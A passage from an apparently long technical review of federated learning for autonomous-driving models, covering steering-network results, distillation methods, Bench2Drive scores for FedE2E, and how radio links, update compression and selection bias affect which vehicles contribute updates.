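On images from the CARLA driving simulator, FADNet had an error of 0.203, while a larger, centrally trained Inception network with 21.8 million parameters had an error of 0.297. The Inception network did only slightly better than a baseline that always predicted the same steering angle, which had an error of 0.348.

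The size of the network cannot explain the result, because FADNet had an error of 0.303 when Nguyen and colleagues trained it centrally, and federated training on the same images cut that error by a third. With a second network, DroNet, federated training also reduced the error on the CARLA images, from 0.333 to 0.244, but raised it from 0.110 to 0.152 on real road images from the Udacity dataset. Averaging many copies may have smoothed out some of their individual errors on CARLA, or the central baselines may have had poor training settings. In either case, the CARLA figures are weak evidence that serverless training generally beats pooling the data.

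The group used one version of FADNet, trained on images from an indoor simulator, to steer a small robot around a building. It processed about 12 images per second, and the robot did not hit any obstacles.

### Learning from the most confident car

Averaging parameters works badly when local models have drifted far apart. Knowledge distillation avoids the problem by training the global model (the student) to imitate the clients' models (the teachers). In FedDF, an early federated version, the server runs a set of images through every client's model, averages the outputs and trains the student to reproduce the average.

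Researchers at Arizona State University, Toyota InfoTech Labs and Georgia State University chose a single teacher for each image instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Federated Distillation for Vision-Based Lane-Centering*, begin with the average of the clients' models. For each image, the server then finds the client model that appears most confident, and trains the global model to reproduce the values in that model's last hidden layer. The server needs images but no recorded steering angles. Its measure of confidence is the entropy of the hidden layer's values $x_i$,

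$$H=-\sum_i x_i\log x_i$$

with a lower value taken to mean more confidence.

In the main test, five clients each held one trip from the Udacity data. With PilotNet, a steering network with 559,000 parameters, the method's error was 11.3% lower than FedAvg's and 9% lower than FedDF's. With a smaller network, its error was 4.2% lower than FedAvg's. When Chen and colleagues mixed the trips evenly among the clients, the gain disappeared, and PilotNet's error was 0.0297 with the method and 0.0293 with FedAvg. This makes sense, because no client then has more data from a particular road than the others do. The method also did worse than FedAvg and FedDF for about the first 30 of 100 rounds, while the teachers were still poor.

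The group checked the confidence measure by training one model on each trip and testing all five on every trip. On every trip, the model trained on that trip had the lowest error and the lowest entropy, so entropy identified the right teacher. Entropy was less reliable for ranking the other models. On two of the five trips, the model with the second-lowest entropy had the highest error. The server could therefore choose a very bad teacher if none of the clients had driven a road. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the server's images came from the same five trips as the clients' data.

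### How small steering errors compound

None of these error figures is good evidence of whether a car would stay in its lane. For example, a car might travel at 15 metres per second with 0.85 m between its side and the lane marking, and its front wheels pointing 0.1 degrees too far left. With typical steering gear, that is about 1.5 degrees at the steering wheel. If the error persists, the car's sideways offset grows with the square of the time, reaching 7 cm after one second and taking the car across the marking after about three and a half seconds. An error of the same size that alternates between left and right twenty times a second gives the same RMSE, but the car ends up only about a centimetre off.

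A network trained only on good driving may fail to correct a drift that a human driver would notice and correct. Nearly all its training images show the road from the middle of the lane, so its predictions can get worse as the car drifts and the view becomes less familiar. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how these errors compound and proposes DAgger, a method in which the expert provides the correct action for situations that the learner got into.

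A theoretical bound gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each decision, as long as it is in situations the expert would encounter. Over a drive of $H$ decisions, the expected cost of its mistakes is at most of the order of

$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the $H$ decisions and can spoil all the later ones. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, points out that one minute of driving at 20 decisions a second takes 1,200 decisions. If $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, isolated mistakes would affect an average of 0.12 decisions per minute, whereas the bound allows 144. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on this quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during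 training.

Steering can be harder still, because an angle can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. They also identify ways to avoid this worst case, such as having the network commit to several actions at a time. Plain imitation also works if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Pooling experience from many drivers might help provide that range, since together they cover more lane positions and small corrections than one driver does. The steering studies could not test this, because none of their networks drove a car on a real or simulated road.

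Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop error predicts driving. They trained 45 steering models with different data and settings, then let each drive in CARLA. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and driving success in an unfamiliar town had a strength of only 0.39 (1 would be perfect). It rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car sees when it is off course. Two models had similar errors, but one completed most trials while the other crashed in every trial, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

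In 12 comparisons, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver only six times. An 11.3% reduction in steering error could therefore come with better driving, worse driving or no change. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it remains unclear whether current open-loop tests reflect performance on the road.

Errors do not always build up, though. Kieto trained a network of 1.36 million parameters on 3.3 hours of simulated driving, and it drove for hours in CARLA without a collision, including on routes outside its training data. The task was relatively easy because there was no other traffic and the simulator supplied the exact position of the lane ahead. The training drives began slightly off-centre, which may have taught the network to recover.

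### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Bench2Drive, the main closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around a difficult situation such as merging or passing an obstacle. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the routes average about 150 m and cover all twelve of the simulator's towns.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a route counts as successful if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with every violation. A car that completes 80% of a route with an infraction score of 0.7 gets 56. The benchmark then averages these scores over the routes.

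A driving score of about 50 does not require much skill. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline that ignores its sensors, travels at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On a standard subset of ten routes, the baseline scored 48.57 and succeeded on two.

### FedE2E: one upload from each organisation

In *FedE2E*, Tao Lian and Antonio López of the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona report a federated driving model's scores on all 220 routes. López also worked on the 2018 study of open-loop error. An earlier federated system, CRCHFL, was also tested in CARLA, but the tests used selected scenes in two towns and produced no benchmark scores.

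The clients in FedE2E are organisations, such as companies and research institutes. Each trains a driving model on its own recordings and uploads it once, which suits an organisation that is willing to share a finished model but not to join a long training programme. The server merges the uploaded models using its own recordings, which are labelled with the driver's actions.

Every client uses the same type of network, CIL++. It takes camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and outputs steering and acceleration. The training data come from four simulated towns, with 72,459 to 125,655 samples each. In the main test, the server holds the Town12 data, and three clients hold the data from Town03, Town13 and Town15.

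The server begins merging by recalibrating the batch normalisation layers in each uploaded network, which rescale signals using stored averages and spreads. Each client's stored values reflect its own town and may not suit images from another. The server runs its own images through each network to replace these values, leaving the learned parameters unchanged.

The server next aligns the networks' features, the internal numbers that represent the scene. Two networks can represent the same thing, such as a car ahead, with quite different numbers. FLEET-MERGE, described earlier, deals with units that appear in a different order, whereas FedE2E looks for a rotation of the whole set of features. The server runs the same images through client $k$'s network and through the initial student, and collects their features in the matrices $X_k$ and $X_s$. It then solves

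$$\min_{R_k}\ \|X_kR_k-X_s\|_F^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad R_k^{\top}R_k=I$$

The server chooses $R_k$ to minimise the sum of squared differences between the rotated client features and the student's. The constraint limits $R_k$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between a client's features. The exact solution is $R_k=UV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $X_k^{\top}X_s=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The server computes $R_k$ once per client and keeps it fixed.

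Distillation comes last. At each position in the feature representation, the server measures how closely each teacher's features agree with those of the others, and converts the results into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The weight of teacher $k$ is

$$w_k=\frac{1-\rho}{K}+\rho\,p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of teachers and $\rho$ is 0.5. With three teachers, each therefore has a weight of at least one sixth. The student trains to reproduce the weighted blend of features and, at the same time, to match the recorded actions in the server's data.

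This rule gives more weight to agreement, while the method of Chen and colleagues gives more weight to confidence. Agreement is a reasonable guide in common situations, but when only one client has data on a situation, the other two could outweigh it. The minimum weight reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Lian and López also tested FedE2E with each step removed in turn. The driving score fell by 5.05 points without the alignment, by 3.03 without the recalibration, and by 1.39 when all teachers had equal weight. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the alignment, which makes the teachers' features comparable.

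### One round and five rounds

The table shows the results after one upload and after five rounds, each averaged over three training runs. Central training uses the pooled data from all four towns.

| Method | Driving score, 1 round | Successful routes | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score, 5 rounds | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 7.05 | 0% | 8.5% | 0.93 | 58.54 | 25.0% |
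| FedProx | 26.32 | 1.8% | 58.4% | 0.47 | 26.86 | 2.6% |
| FedDF | 51.78 | 20.6% | 69.7% | 0.73 | 58.77 | 26.7% |
| FedE2E | 55.85 | 24.7% | 71.5% | 0.78 | 60.35 | 27.0% |
| Central training | 63.30 | 29.2% | 80.1% | 0.78 | – | – |

After one round of FedAvg, the average of the four client models scored 7.05 and completed no route successfully. On their own, the client models had scored between 29.84 (Town15) and 50.01 (Town13). The clients had trained separately for 80 passes through their data, and their parameters were no longer compatible.

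FedAvg nevertheless had the best infraction score, 0.93. Completing 8.5% of a 150 m route means driving about 13 m, which leaves little opportunity to run a red light or hit another car. Bench2Drive's comfort score has a related flaw. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that, across eight models, it correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. A safety or comfort score therefore means little without the distance driven.

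FedAvg recovered strongly with repeated averaging. After five rounds it was only 1.81 points behind FedE2E, and the two-percentage-point difference in success is about four routes out of 220. FedE2E's later rounds are plain FedAvg starting from the distilled model, so its special steps matter most when organisations will upload only once and add little if the clients can keep exchanging models. With the additional rounds, FedE2E's route completion rose from 71.5% to 79.5%, but its infraction score worsened from 0.78 to 0.75.

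By contrast, FedProx's penalty for moving away from the global model may have kept the clients close enough for the first average to be usable, but four more rounds added only half a point. A penalty strong enough to help in one round may prevent a network of this size from learning much afterwards.

### What the server's own data contribute

The one-round gap of nearly 49 points between FedE2E and FedAvg exaggerates the value of FedE2E's design. FedE2E trains the merged model on labelled recordings at the server, which may repair damage from merging, while FedAvg only averages the models. FedDF, which also trains at the server, trails FedE2E by 4.07 points.

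An organisation that acts as the server will want to know how much it gains over training alone. Lian and López repeated the test with each town's data at the server and also scored a model trained only on that town's data.

| Data held by the server | Score from that town alone | FedE2E score | Gain | Successful routes, alone and with FedE2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town03 | 41.88 | 57.47 | 15.6 | 14.6% → 24.1% |
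| Town12 | 46.89 | 55.85 | 9.0 | 14.2% → 24.7% |
| Town13 | 50.01 | 54.12 | 4.1 | 18.8% → 20.2% |
| Town15 | 29.84 | 54.03 | 24.2 | 4.2% → 21.4% |

Every organisation gains, but the one with the best model gains least. Town13, which has the largest dataset, improves by only 4.1 points, while Town15, which has the smallest, improves by 24.2. A company with a large fleet might reasonably question helping its competitors for so small a gain. Collaboration is easier to justify among organisations that have similar amounts of data collected in different places.

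FedE2E also needs suitable labelled data on the server. The organisation running the server must still collect and store data from many drives centrally, so the method only removes the need to pool everyone else's data.

### The distance to the best driving models

FedE2E's network fails on about 71% of routes even when trained with all the data in one place. After one round, the federated version succeeded on 28% of emergency-braking tests and 24% of merging tests, compared with 33% and 29% for the centrally trained version. None of these models is close to being fit for the road, and the comparison mainly shows how much driving ability federated training loses by keeping the data apart.

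FedE2E does better than the benchmark's two pretrained baselines, UniAD and VAD. *nuCarla* (2025) reports that UniAD succeeded on only 16.4% of the routes and VAD on 15.0%. Centrally trained systems have improved greatly since then.

| System | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| FedE2E, five rounds | 60.35 | 27.0% |
| FedE2E's network, trained centrally | 63.30 | 29.2% |
| TFv6, cameras only | 91.6 | 79.5% |
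| TFv6, cameras, lidar and radar | 95.2 | 86.8% |
| ROSE-Drive | 97.71 | 92.7% |

TFv6, a single end-to-end model from Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, learned from 73 hours of driving by an automated expert restricted to information the model could also obtain. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran the released model, it scored 94.47 and succeeded on 85.9% of routes. They also found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with its own. Disabling that feature cut UniAD's score on the ten-route subset from 53.42 to 19.76. The problem affects models that output waypoints and leave steering to this controller, so it should not affect FedE2E's network, which outputs steering directly.

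*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the highest score in the table, but it is a larger system built around an existing driving model, AutoMoT, which scores 89.68 alone. It adds a library of driving skills, a vision-language model that proposes tasks, and feedback controllers. The researchers refined the skills using records from Bench2Drive itself, and the full system scored only 52 on a separate set of longer routes.

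The camera-only TFv6 is the most useful comparison for FedE2E because both use cameras and a ResNet-34 image-processing network. TFv6 scores 28 points higher than FedE2E's network does with central training. Federated training lowers that network's score by 7.5 points after one round and 3.0 after five. On this benchmark, the choice of model and training data affects the score far more than whether the data are in one place.

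Part of the 28-point gap arises because TFv6 trained in the towns where it was tested, while FedE2E's clients had data from only four of the twelve towns. TFv6 also does worse in unfamiliar towns. On another benchmark, with routes averaging 12 km in a single town, its distance-adjusted score fell from 14.65 to 4.04 when Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues left that town out of its training. This drop is a reason to train on data from many places.

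It is unknown whether federated training would lower the score of a model as strong as TFv6 by only a few points. Training TFv6 took four data-centre graphics processors about a week. Organisations acting as clients could run that workload, but the computer in a customer's car could not.

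## Radio links and which vehicles can contribute

A car that has finished its local training still has to deliver the result before the round's deadline. Zeng and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that it does, called the participation probability. The formula simplifies real radio conditions, but it shows how strongly participation depends on the size of the model.

### What decides whether an update arrives

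In each round, a car trains for $I$ steps, each of which processes $b$ bits of data. If its processor needs $c$ cycles per bit and runs at $\phi$ cycles per second, training takes

$$t_{\text{train}}=\frac{I\,b\,c}{\phi}$$

In a round of length $T$, a car that trains for $t_{\text{train}}$ seconds has $\tau=T-t_{\text{train}}$ seconds left to send an update of $S$ bits. Zeng and colleagues ignore the time it takes to broadcast the global model, because a base station has more transmit power and bandwidth than a car.

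The data rate during those $\tau$ seconds comes from Shannon's formula, which gives the highest rate at which a radio channel can carry data without errors:

$$r=B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P\,h\,d^{-\alpha}}{\delta+BN_0}\right)$$

The car transmits with power $P$ over a channel of bandwidth $B$. Its signal weakens with the distance $d$ to the base station, at a rate set by the path-loss exponent $\alpha$. Zeng and colleagues use 2.5, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to less than a fifth. The denominator is the sum of the interference $\delta$ from cars in other cells that use the same frequencies and the background noise, which is the noise density $N_0$ times the bandwidth. Cars in the same cell do not interfere with one another, because the base station gives each its own channel.

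The factor $h$ represents fading. Buildings and other vehicles reflect the signal, and the reflected copies reinforce or cancel each other depending on the car's exact position. When there is no direct path to the mast, engineers commonly use the Rayleigh model, in which $h$ has an average of 1 and exceeds any value $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. The received power is then below a tenth of its average about 10% of the time.

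The update arrives if the rate is at least $S/\tau$. Substituting Shannon's formula and solving for $h$ gives the weakest fading gain that is still good enough:

$$h_{\min}=\frac{\delta+BN_0}{P\,d^{-\alpha}}\left(2^{S/(B\tau)}-1\right)$$

The participation probability is the chance that $h$ exceeds this value:

$$p=\exp\!\left[-\frac{\delta+BN_0}{P\,d^{-\alpha}}\left(2^{S/(B\tau)}-1\right)\right]$$

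The fraction compares the unwanted power at the mast with the average power of the car's own signal. The bracket is the signal-to-interference ratio the car needs to finish sending its update on time. Distance is raised to a power, while the size of the update appears in an exponent, so a car can be somewhat further away and still get through, but an update that is somewhat too large will almost never arrive.

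### The published settings and a worked example

With the settings that Zeng and colleagues publish, the probability is zero, because 20 training steps of 1,000 bits each take up the whole 0.02-second round. This makes $\tau$ zero, so no upload can finish. The simulated cars evidently did upload, since the training converged, so the simulation must have differed from the published settings.

Halving the number of steps to 10 leaves 0.01 seconds for the upload and makes the formula usable. This example keeps the published bandwidth of 1 MHz and maximum power of 1 watt, and assumes the car is 1 km from the mast. Another car, in a neighbouring cell, transmits at 1 watt on the same frequencies from 3 km away. The interference is $(1/3)^{2.5}$, or 0.064, times as strong as the first car's average signal. The noise is negligible, at about a ten-millionth of the signal.

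The network that sets the speed controller's gains has about 131 parameters. At 32 bits each, the update is 4,192 bits, and

$$p=\exp\!\left[-0.064\times\left(2^{4192/10000}-1\right)\right]=\exp(-0.064\times0.337)\approx0.98$$

The table repeats the calculation for larger models, including two steering networks from the previous section.

| Update | Parameters | Size | Time to upload | Probability of arriving |
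|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-setting network | 131 | 4,192 bits | 0.01 s | 0.98 |
| Ten times larger | 1,310 | 41,920 bits | 0.01 s | 0.33 |
| Twenty times larger | 2,620 | 83,840 bits | 0.01 s | under one in a billion |
| FADNet | 317,729 | 10.2 million bits | 0.01 s | effectively 0 |
| FADNet | 317,729 | 10.2 million bits | 20 s | 0.97 |
| Inception network | 21.8 million | 698 million bits | 20 s | effectively 0 |
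| Inception network | 21.8 million | 698 million bits | 23 min | 0.97 |

To send FADNet in 0.01 seconds, a car would need about a gigabit per second from a 1 MHz channel. With a 20-second deadline, it would usually succeed. The Inception network needs a 23-minute deadline for the same chance of success, and in that time a car at 50 km/h would travel 19 km and pass through many cells. Each switch between masts, called a handover, can interrupt the transfer.

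One simplification behind these figures is that the formula holds fading constant during the upload. A moving car passes from a strong signal to a weak one within centimetres, so the rate over a long upload reflects the average of many fades. In the example, the average rate is about 3.4 million bits per second. At that rate, FADNet would take 3 seconds to upload and the Inception network nearly three and a half minutes, during which the car would still travel almost 3 km.

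The formula also treats interference as constant, although the interfering car's signal fades too. Averaging over that fading, and leaving out the negligible noise, gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+0.064\left(2^{S/(B\tau)}-1\right)}$$

The smallest update still has a 98% chance of arriving. The update twenty times larger now has a 4% chance, because it occasionally gets through while the interferer's signal is in a deep fade. A FADNet update still has no realistic chance of arriving within 0.01 seconds.

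The path-loss model matters more. *FedPGT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for 5.9 GHz signals in streets where buildings block the direct path. Over 1 km, it predicts a signal about four million times weaker than the model of Zeng and colleagues does. With the same 1-watt transmitter, noise is more than half as strong as the signal, and the chance for the smallest update drops from 0.98 to about 0.82. The example is therefore optimistic for a car among tall buildings.

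### Uplink rates measured from moving cars

The example gives each car a 1 MHz channel, a small share of a modern cell's bandwidth. A single phone with little competition gets much more. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) used repeated bulk transfers over the three main US networks to measure the best rates available to a car driving around Minneapolis at 16 to 65 km/h, with stops at junctions.

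| Network | Average uplink, million bits per second | Average downlink, million bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 47 | 262.9 |
| T-Mobile | 77.7 | 526.7 |
| Verizon | 71.8 | 570 |

At 47 million bits per second, FADNet's update takes about 0.2 seconds to send and the Inception network's takes about 15 seconds. Four cameras and one lidar on the same group's test car produce 309 million bits per second, four times the best average uplink. A car on these networks could upload a model of moderate size but not a live stream of all its sensor data.

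Averages hide long periods of poor service, however. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (Zhang, Sleder and colleagues, 2026) reports uplink rates across US carriers, with no breakdown by speed. Almost 70% of the measurements were below 10 million bits per second, and 90% were below 40 million. At 10 million, uploading FADNet takes one second and uploading the Inception network takes 70 seconds. A server that set its deadline by the Minneapolis averages could therefore miss updates from a large part of the fleet in every round.

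The uplink is slower by design because phone users mostly download. Operators give the downlink more of the available time slots and speed it up with techniques such as multiple antennas and combined frequency bands. In the 2026 measurements, the downlink was 8 to 15 times faster.

Movement also makes delivery less regular. Fezeu and colleagues found that a car driving in a loop and making turns could switch back and forth between masts within 15 seconds. These unnecessary handovers delayed frames of sensor data by up to 85%. A model update can tolerate a delay that would be dangerous for remote driving, but only if the round's deadline allows for it.

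### More transmit power

Transmit power also appears in the formula, and Zeng and colleagues use it to favour cars whose data should help most. The base station offers contracts that each pair a transmit power with a reward, and each car chooses one. It sets the rewards so that a car with better data gains most by choosing a contract with higher power. Cars whose data would slow training earn nothing and do not transmit. In simulation, the global model reached a loss of 0.05 after about 30 rounds, compared with about 50 when every car used full power or a random power.

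This approach helps selected cars but disadvantages others. In the worked example, interference is the only obstacle, so doubling every car's power would leave the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. Raising everyone's power helps only where noise is the problem, such as between tall buildings or at the edge of a large rural cell. Higher power also uses more of the car's energy.

### Sending the largest changes first

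Reducing $S$ is more effective because it shrinks the exponent. A gradient has one entry per parameter, and usually a few entries are much larger than the rest. FedPGT, which Yan and colleagues published in September 2026, sends the largest entries first and continues in descending order until the connection ends. If the car drives out of range halfway through, the server still uses what it has received. Several of the methods they compare it with discard an incomplete upload.

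A car sends two numbers for each entry, its value and its position in the list. For a network the size of FADNet, the value takes 32 bits and the position 19, a total of 51. Sending 1% of the entries takes about 162,000 bits, compared with 10.2 million for the complete list. On the worked example's channel, those 162,000 bits would arrive within a tenth of a second with probability 0.88. If a car sends more than about 63% of the entries, sending the complete list without positions would take fewer bits.

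The method relies on how quickly the entries shrink. Yan and colleagues assume that the $i$-th largest entry is at most $C\,i^{-a}$ for some constants $C$ and $a>\tfrac12$. If the car sends the $k$ largest entries, the squared error from leaving out the rest is at most

$$\frac{2C^2a}{2a-1}\,(k+1)^{-(2a-1)}$$

Sending 99 entries reduces this bound by 99% when $a=1$, but by only 60% when $a=0.6$. The saving therefore depends on the model and the stage of training. Yan and colleagues estimated $a$ from real gradients and found that it rose during training, so a car can send less in later rounds.

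In each short time slot, a roadside unit also decides which vehicles may use which part of the spectrum, and at what power. Once a vehicle has sent most of its large entries, the unit gives its part of the spectrum to other vehicles. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that a few large entries from many vehicles reduce the error more than complete updates from a few vehicles.

Yan and colleagues tested the method in a simulated street grid with a single roadside unit, but not on a driving controller. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, by 3.65% over the alternatives. On Argoverse, a dataset of real traffic, it reduced the error in predicting where other road users would go by 12.66%. All the methods did about equally well at 5 metres per second and with 20 MHz of bandwidth. The method's advantage appeared at 25 metres per second or with only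 10 MHz, when many full uploads failed.

FedPGT drops the entries it does not send, so a parameter that needs a small change in the same direction on every car could go a long time without being updated. The vehicles also compute only one gradient per round, whereas FedAvg's clients take many steps before uploading, so FedPGT may need more rounds to learn the same amount.

Another way to shrink the update is to train only part of the model. In *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks*, Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues (2026) freeze most of a large pretrained network and train small added modules called adapters. The cars exchange the adapters and a few output layers. This suits models that are far too large to upload in full. However, the frozen part can't learn from the fleet, and each car still needs enough memory and computing power to run the whole network during training.

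### One bit per parameter

A car can also send every parameter with much less precision. In the most extreme version, it sends one bit for each. Suppose a parameter may move by at most 0.02 in a round, and local training has raised it by 0.01. The car sends a 1 with probability 0.75 and a 0 otherwise, and the server reads a 1 as +0.02 and a 0 as −0.02. The average reading is

$$0.75\times0.02-0.25\times0.02=0.01$$

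which is correct, although every individual reading is wrong. The errors shrink when the server averages many cars. With 26 cars that all made the same change, the typical error would be about 0.003, a third of the change itself. One-bit updates therefore work better with many cars per round than with few.

In October 2026, Salehi, Aras and colleagues tested one-bit updates in *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*. In their simulation, 50 cars learned which road to take at each junction and exchanged models with one roadside unit over a short-range radio standard for vehicles. Their method also adds random noise for privacy. The main results follow, with the same privacy setting wherever they used noise.

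| | Full precision, no privacy noise | One bit, independent noise | One bit, paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that received the global model | 51.8% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Uploads that arrived, of those started | 75.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Updates averaged per round | 19.6 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Mean travel time | 152.6 s | 194.9 s | 167.0 s |

One-bit encoding cut the signed upload from 113.76 to 8.65 kilobytes. A typical successful upload took 0.25 seconds instead of 2.54, so it was much more likely to finish while the car was in range. A variant of the paired method delivered 99.5% of uploads.

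The downlink was the larger obstacle. Across all the methods tested, only 51.8% to 55.6% of cars received the current global model, and a car without it could not contribute an update. The roadside unit sent the model at full precision, so compressing the uploads did not help more cars receive it. If every car had received the model, a 99.4% upload delivery rate would have produced almost 50 updates per round instead of 26.5.

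This result conflicts with the assumption, made by Zeng's group and in the FedPGT study, that the downlink takes negligible time. The difference is partly due to design. A base station that broadcasts can reach every listening car at once, whereas the roadside unit of Salehi and colleagues handled one transfer at a time and queued the other cars. A cellular broadcast would probably reach more cars, but it would still miss those in tunnels or outside coverage.

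The full-precision cars had the shortest average trips, despite contributing a quarter fewer updates. They also had no privacy noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression. Travel times varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 53 seconds for the three methods. The study is good evidence that small updates arrive more often, but weak evidence that they produce a better model.

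Compression also makes fixed overheads matter more. Each update carries a digital signature, which lets the server check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. The standard signature in the study takes 2,420 bytes, more than a quarter of the one-bit upload. When Salehi and colleagues switched to a scheme with 17,088-byte signatures, the success rate of upload attempts fell from 97.0% to 48.2%, though retries raised overall delivery to 93.1%. The choice of signature hardly mattered for full-precision updates.

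### Accepting late updates

The server could set a longer deadline. A round of several minutes, or even a day, would do little harm to a car's driving, but training would be slower because cars that finish quickly would have to wait for the others.

Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting the server use each update when it arrives. The steering experiment described earlier did this, and gave late updates less weight because a direction that improved an old global model may not improve the current one. *QoS-Aware Federated Learning for Multimodal In-Cabin Interaction in Smart Vehicles* (2026) uses a more general rule, in which an update that is $\Delta$ steps behind has its weight multiplied by

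$$(1+\Delta)^{-\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the factor is the same as in the steering experiment. A smaller $\beta$ preserves more of what slow cars have learned but lets more outdated directions into the global model.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility-Aware Asynchronous Federated Learning with Dynamic Sparsification*, analysed how delay affects training when cars connect only intermittently. One term in their error bound grows with the square of the delay, so a car that has gone twice as long without a new global model adds four times as much to that term. Their analysis also shows that driving faster shortens each contact but makes contacts more frequent. A car crossing a 300 m coverage zone has 60 seconds to upload at 5 metres per second, but only 12 seconds at 25 metres per second. The faster car also reaches the next zone sooner, so its model is less out of date. On balance,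 driving faster helps training at low speeds, but at high speeds the harm from shorter contacts outweighs the benefit of more frequent ones.

The algorithm adjusts how many gradient entries a car uploads based on the length of each contact. Unlike FedPGT, it keeps the entries that the car could not send and adds them to the next upload, so small changes that recur eventually add up to one large enough to send. Compared with the best alternatives, it improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.76% and reduced the trajectory prediction error on Argoverse by 9.46%. The car needs extra memory to store the unsent entries, which can become outdated.

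Many asynchronous methods also assume that every update arrives complete. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) points out that this includes FedAsync and FedBuff, two well-known methods that weight late updates or collect them in a buffer. Asynchronous methods also usually measure lateness in model versions rather than seconds. If a server produces a new version every minute, a car parked overnight in an underground garage will be hundreds of versions behind by morning, even though its recordings are as useful as they were the evening before.

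### Poorly covered roads

Uneven participation biases the global model towards the cars that report most often. The cars that fail to report are often in particular places with their own kinds of road, so some kinds of driving are under-represented. Borazjani and colleagues call this selection bias.

The participation formula shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 90% of a fleet drives in a city, 1 km from a mast, and 10% drives on country roads, 4 km from one. All the cars hold the same amount of data, and the other settings are those of the worked example. The 131-parameter update arrives with probability 0.98 from the city and 0.50 from the country. The country cars' expected share of the updates is then about

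$$\frac{0.1\times0.50}{0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.50}\approx5.4\%$$

which is roughly half their share of the fleet. If the model is four times larger, the probabilities fall to 0.87 and 0.011, and the country cars' share falls to about 0.14%. The server would still receive most of the city's updates, so the training might appear to be going well while it had almost stopped learning from country roads. Compression therefore makes the fleet's data more representative as well as speeding up the uploads.

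Cell sites tend to be further apart where fewer people live. *Performance Comparison of 5G NR Uplink MIMO and Uplink Carrier Aggregations* (2025) describes field tests around Toledo, Ohio. The downtown route had three sites nearby and strong signals throughout. Another route, chosen with farm equipment and home broadband in mind, was further from its serving sites most of the way and had weaker radio conditions. A controller trained mainly on updates from downtown areas would get less training on fast bends, steep lanes and loose surfaces.

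Some methods add to the bias by choosing vehicles according to their connection. In *Digital Twin-Enabled Mobility-Aware Cooperative Caching in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026), the server predicts how long each vehicle will stay within range of a roadside unit and, to avoid wasted work, selects only those that will stay long enough to train and upload. But if a round takes 30 seconds and the zone is 600 m long, this excludes every vehicle faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h), and therefore most motorway driving. The in-cabin method mentioned above also adjusts each update's weight according to the link's reliability. If better links get more weight, a poorly connected car has less influence both because it reports less often and because each of its updates counts for less.

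Borazjani and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles and varied the share taking part from 25% to 100% to imitate frequent handovers. Their method did best at every level. However, varying only the number of participants does not test for selection bias. That would also require removing vehicles according to where they drove, then measuring performance on those roads.

A server that knows each car's participation probability can correct the average by dividing each car's weight by that probability. A car that participates in half the rounds would then count double in the rounds it joins. The correction is practical when probabilities differ moderately, but a car with a probability of 0.011 would count about 90 times as much as one that always participates, so a single unusual or faulty update could dominate the round. Weighting also cannot recover data from a car that never connects.

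Storing the data until the car has a good connection is more promising. A car that drives over a mountain pass without coverage can train and upload that night from its owner's home. Borazjani and colleagues note that a parked electric car at a charger may have ample energy, a stable connection and an idle computer. But the car must keep the recording until then, and it may not have enough memory. Waiting for a charger would also favour owners who can charge at home, and it would do little for cars that are both driven and parked where coverage is poor.

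## Network load and loss of connection across a fleet

One car can send an update in seconds, but a whole fleet sending updates in every round puts a heavy load on the network. The Inception steering network has 21.8 million parameters, so at 32 bits each, one upload is 87 megabytes. If a million cars each took part in 100 rounds, they would upload 8.7 petabytes, or 8.7 million gigabytes. They would download the same amount unless the network broadcast each global model to many cars at once.

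The same calculation for other models gives totals that range from trivial to impossible.

| What each car uploads | One upload | 100 rounds, one car | 100 rounds, a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
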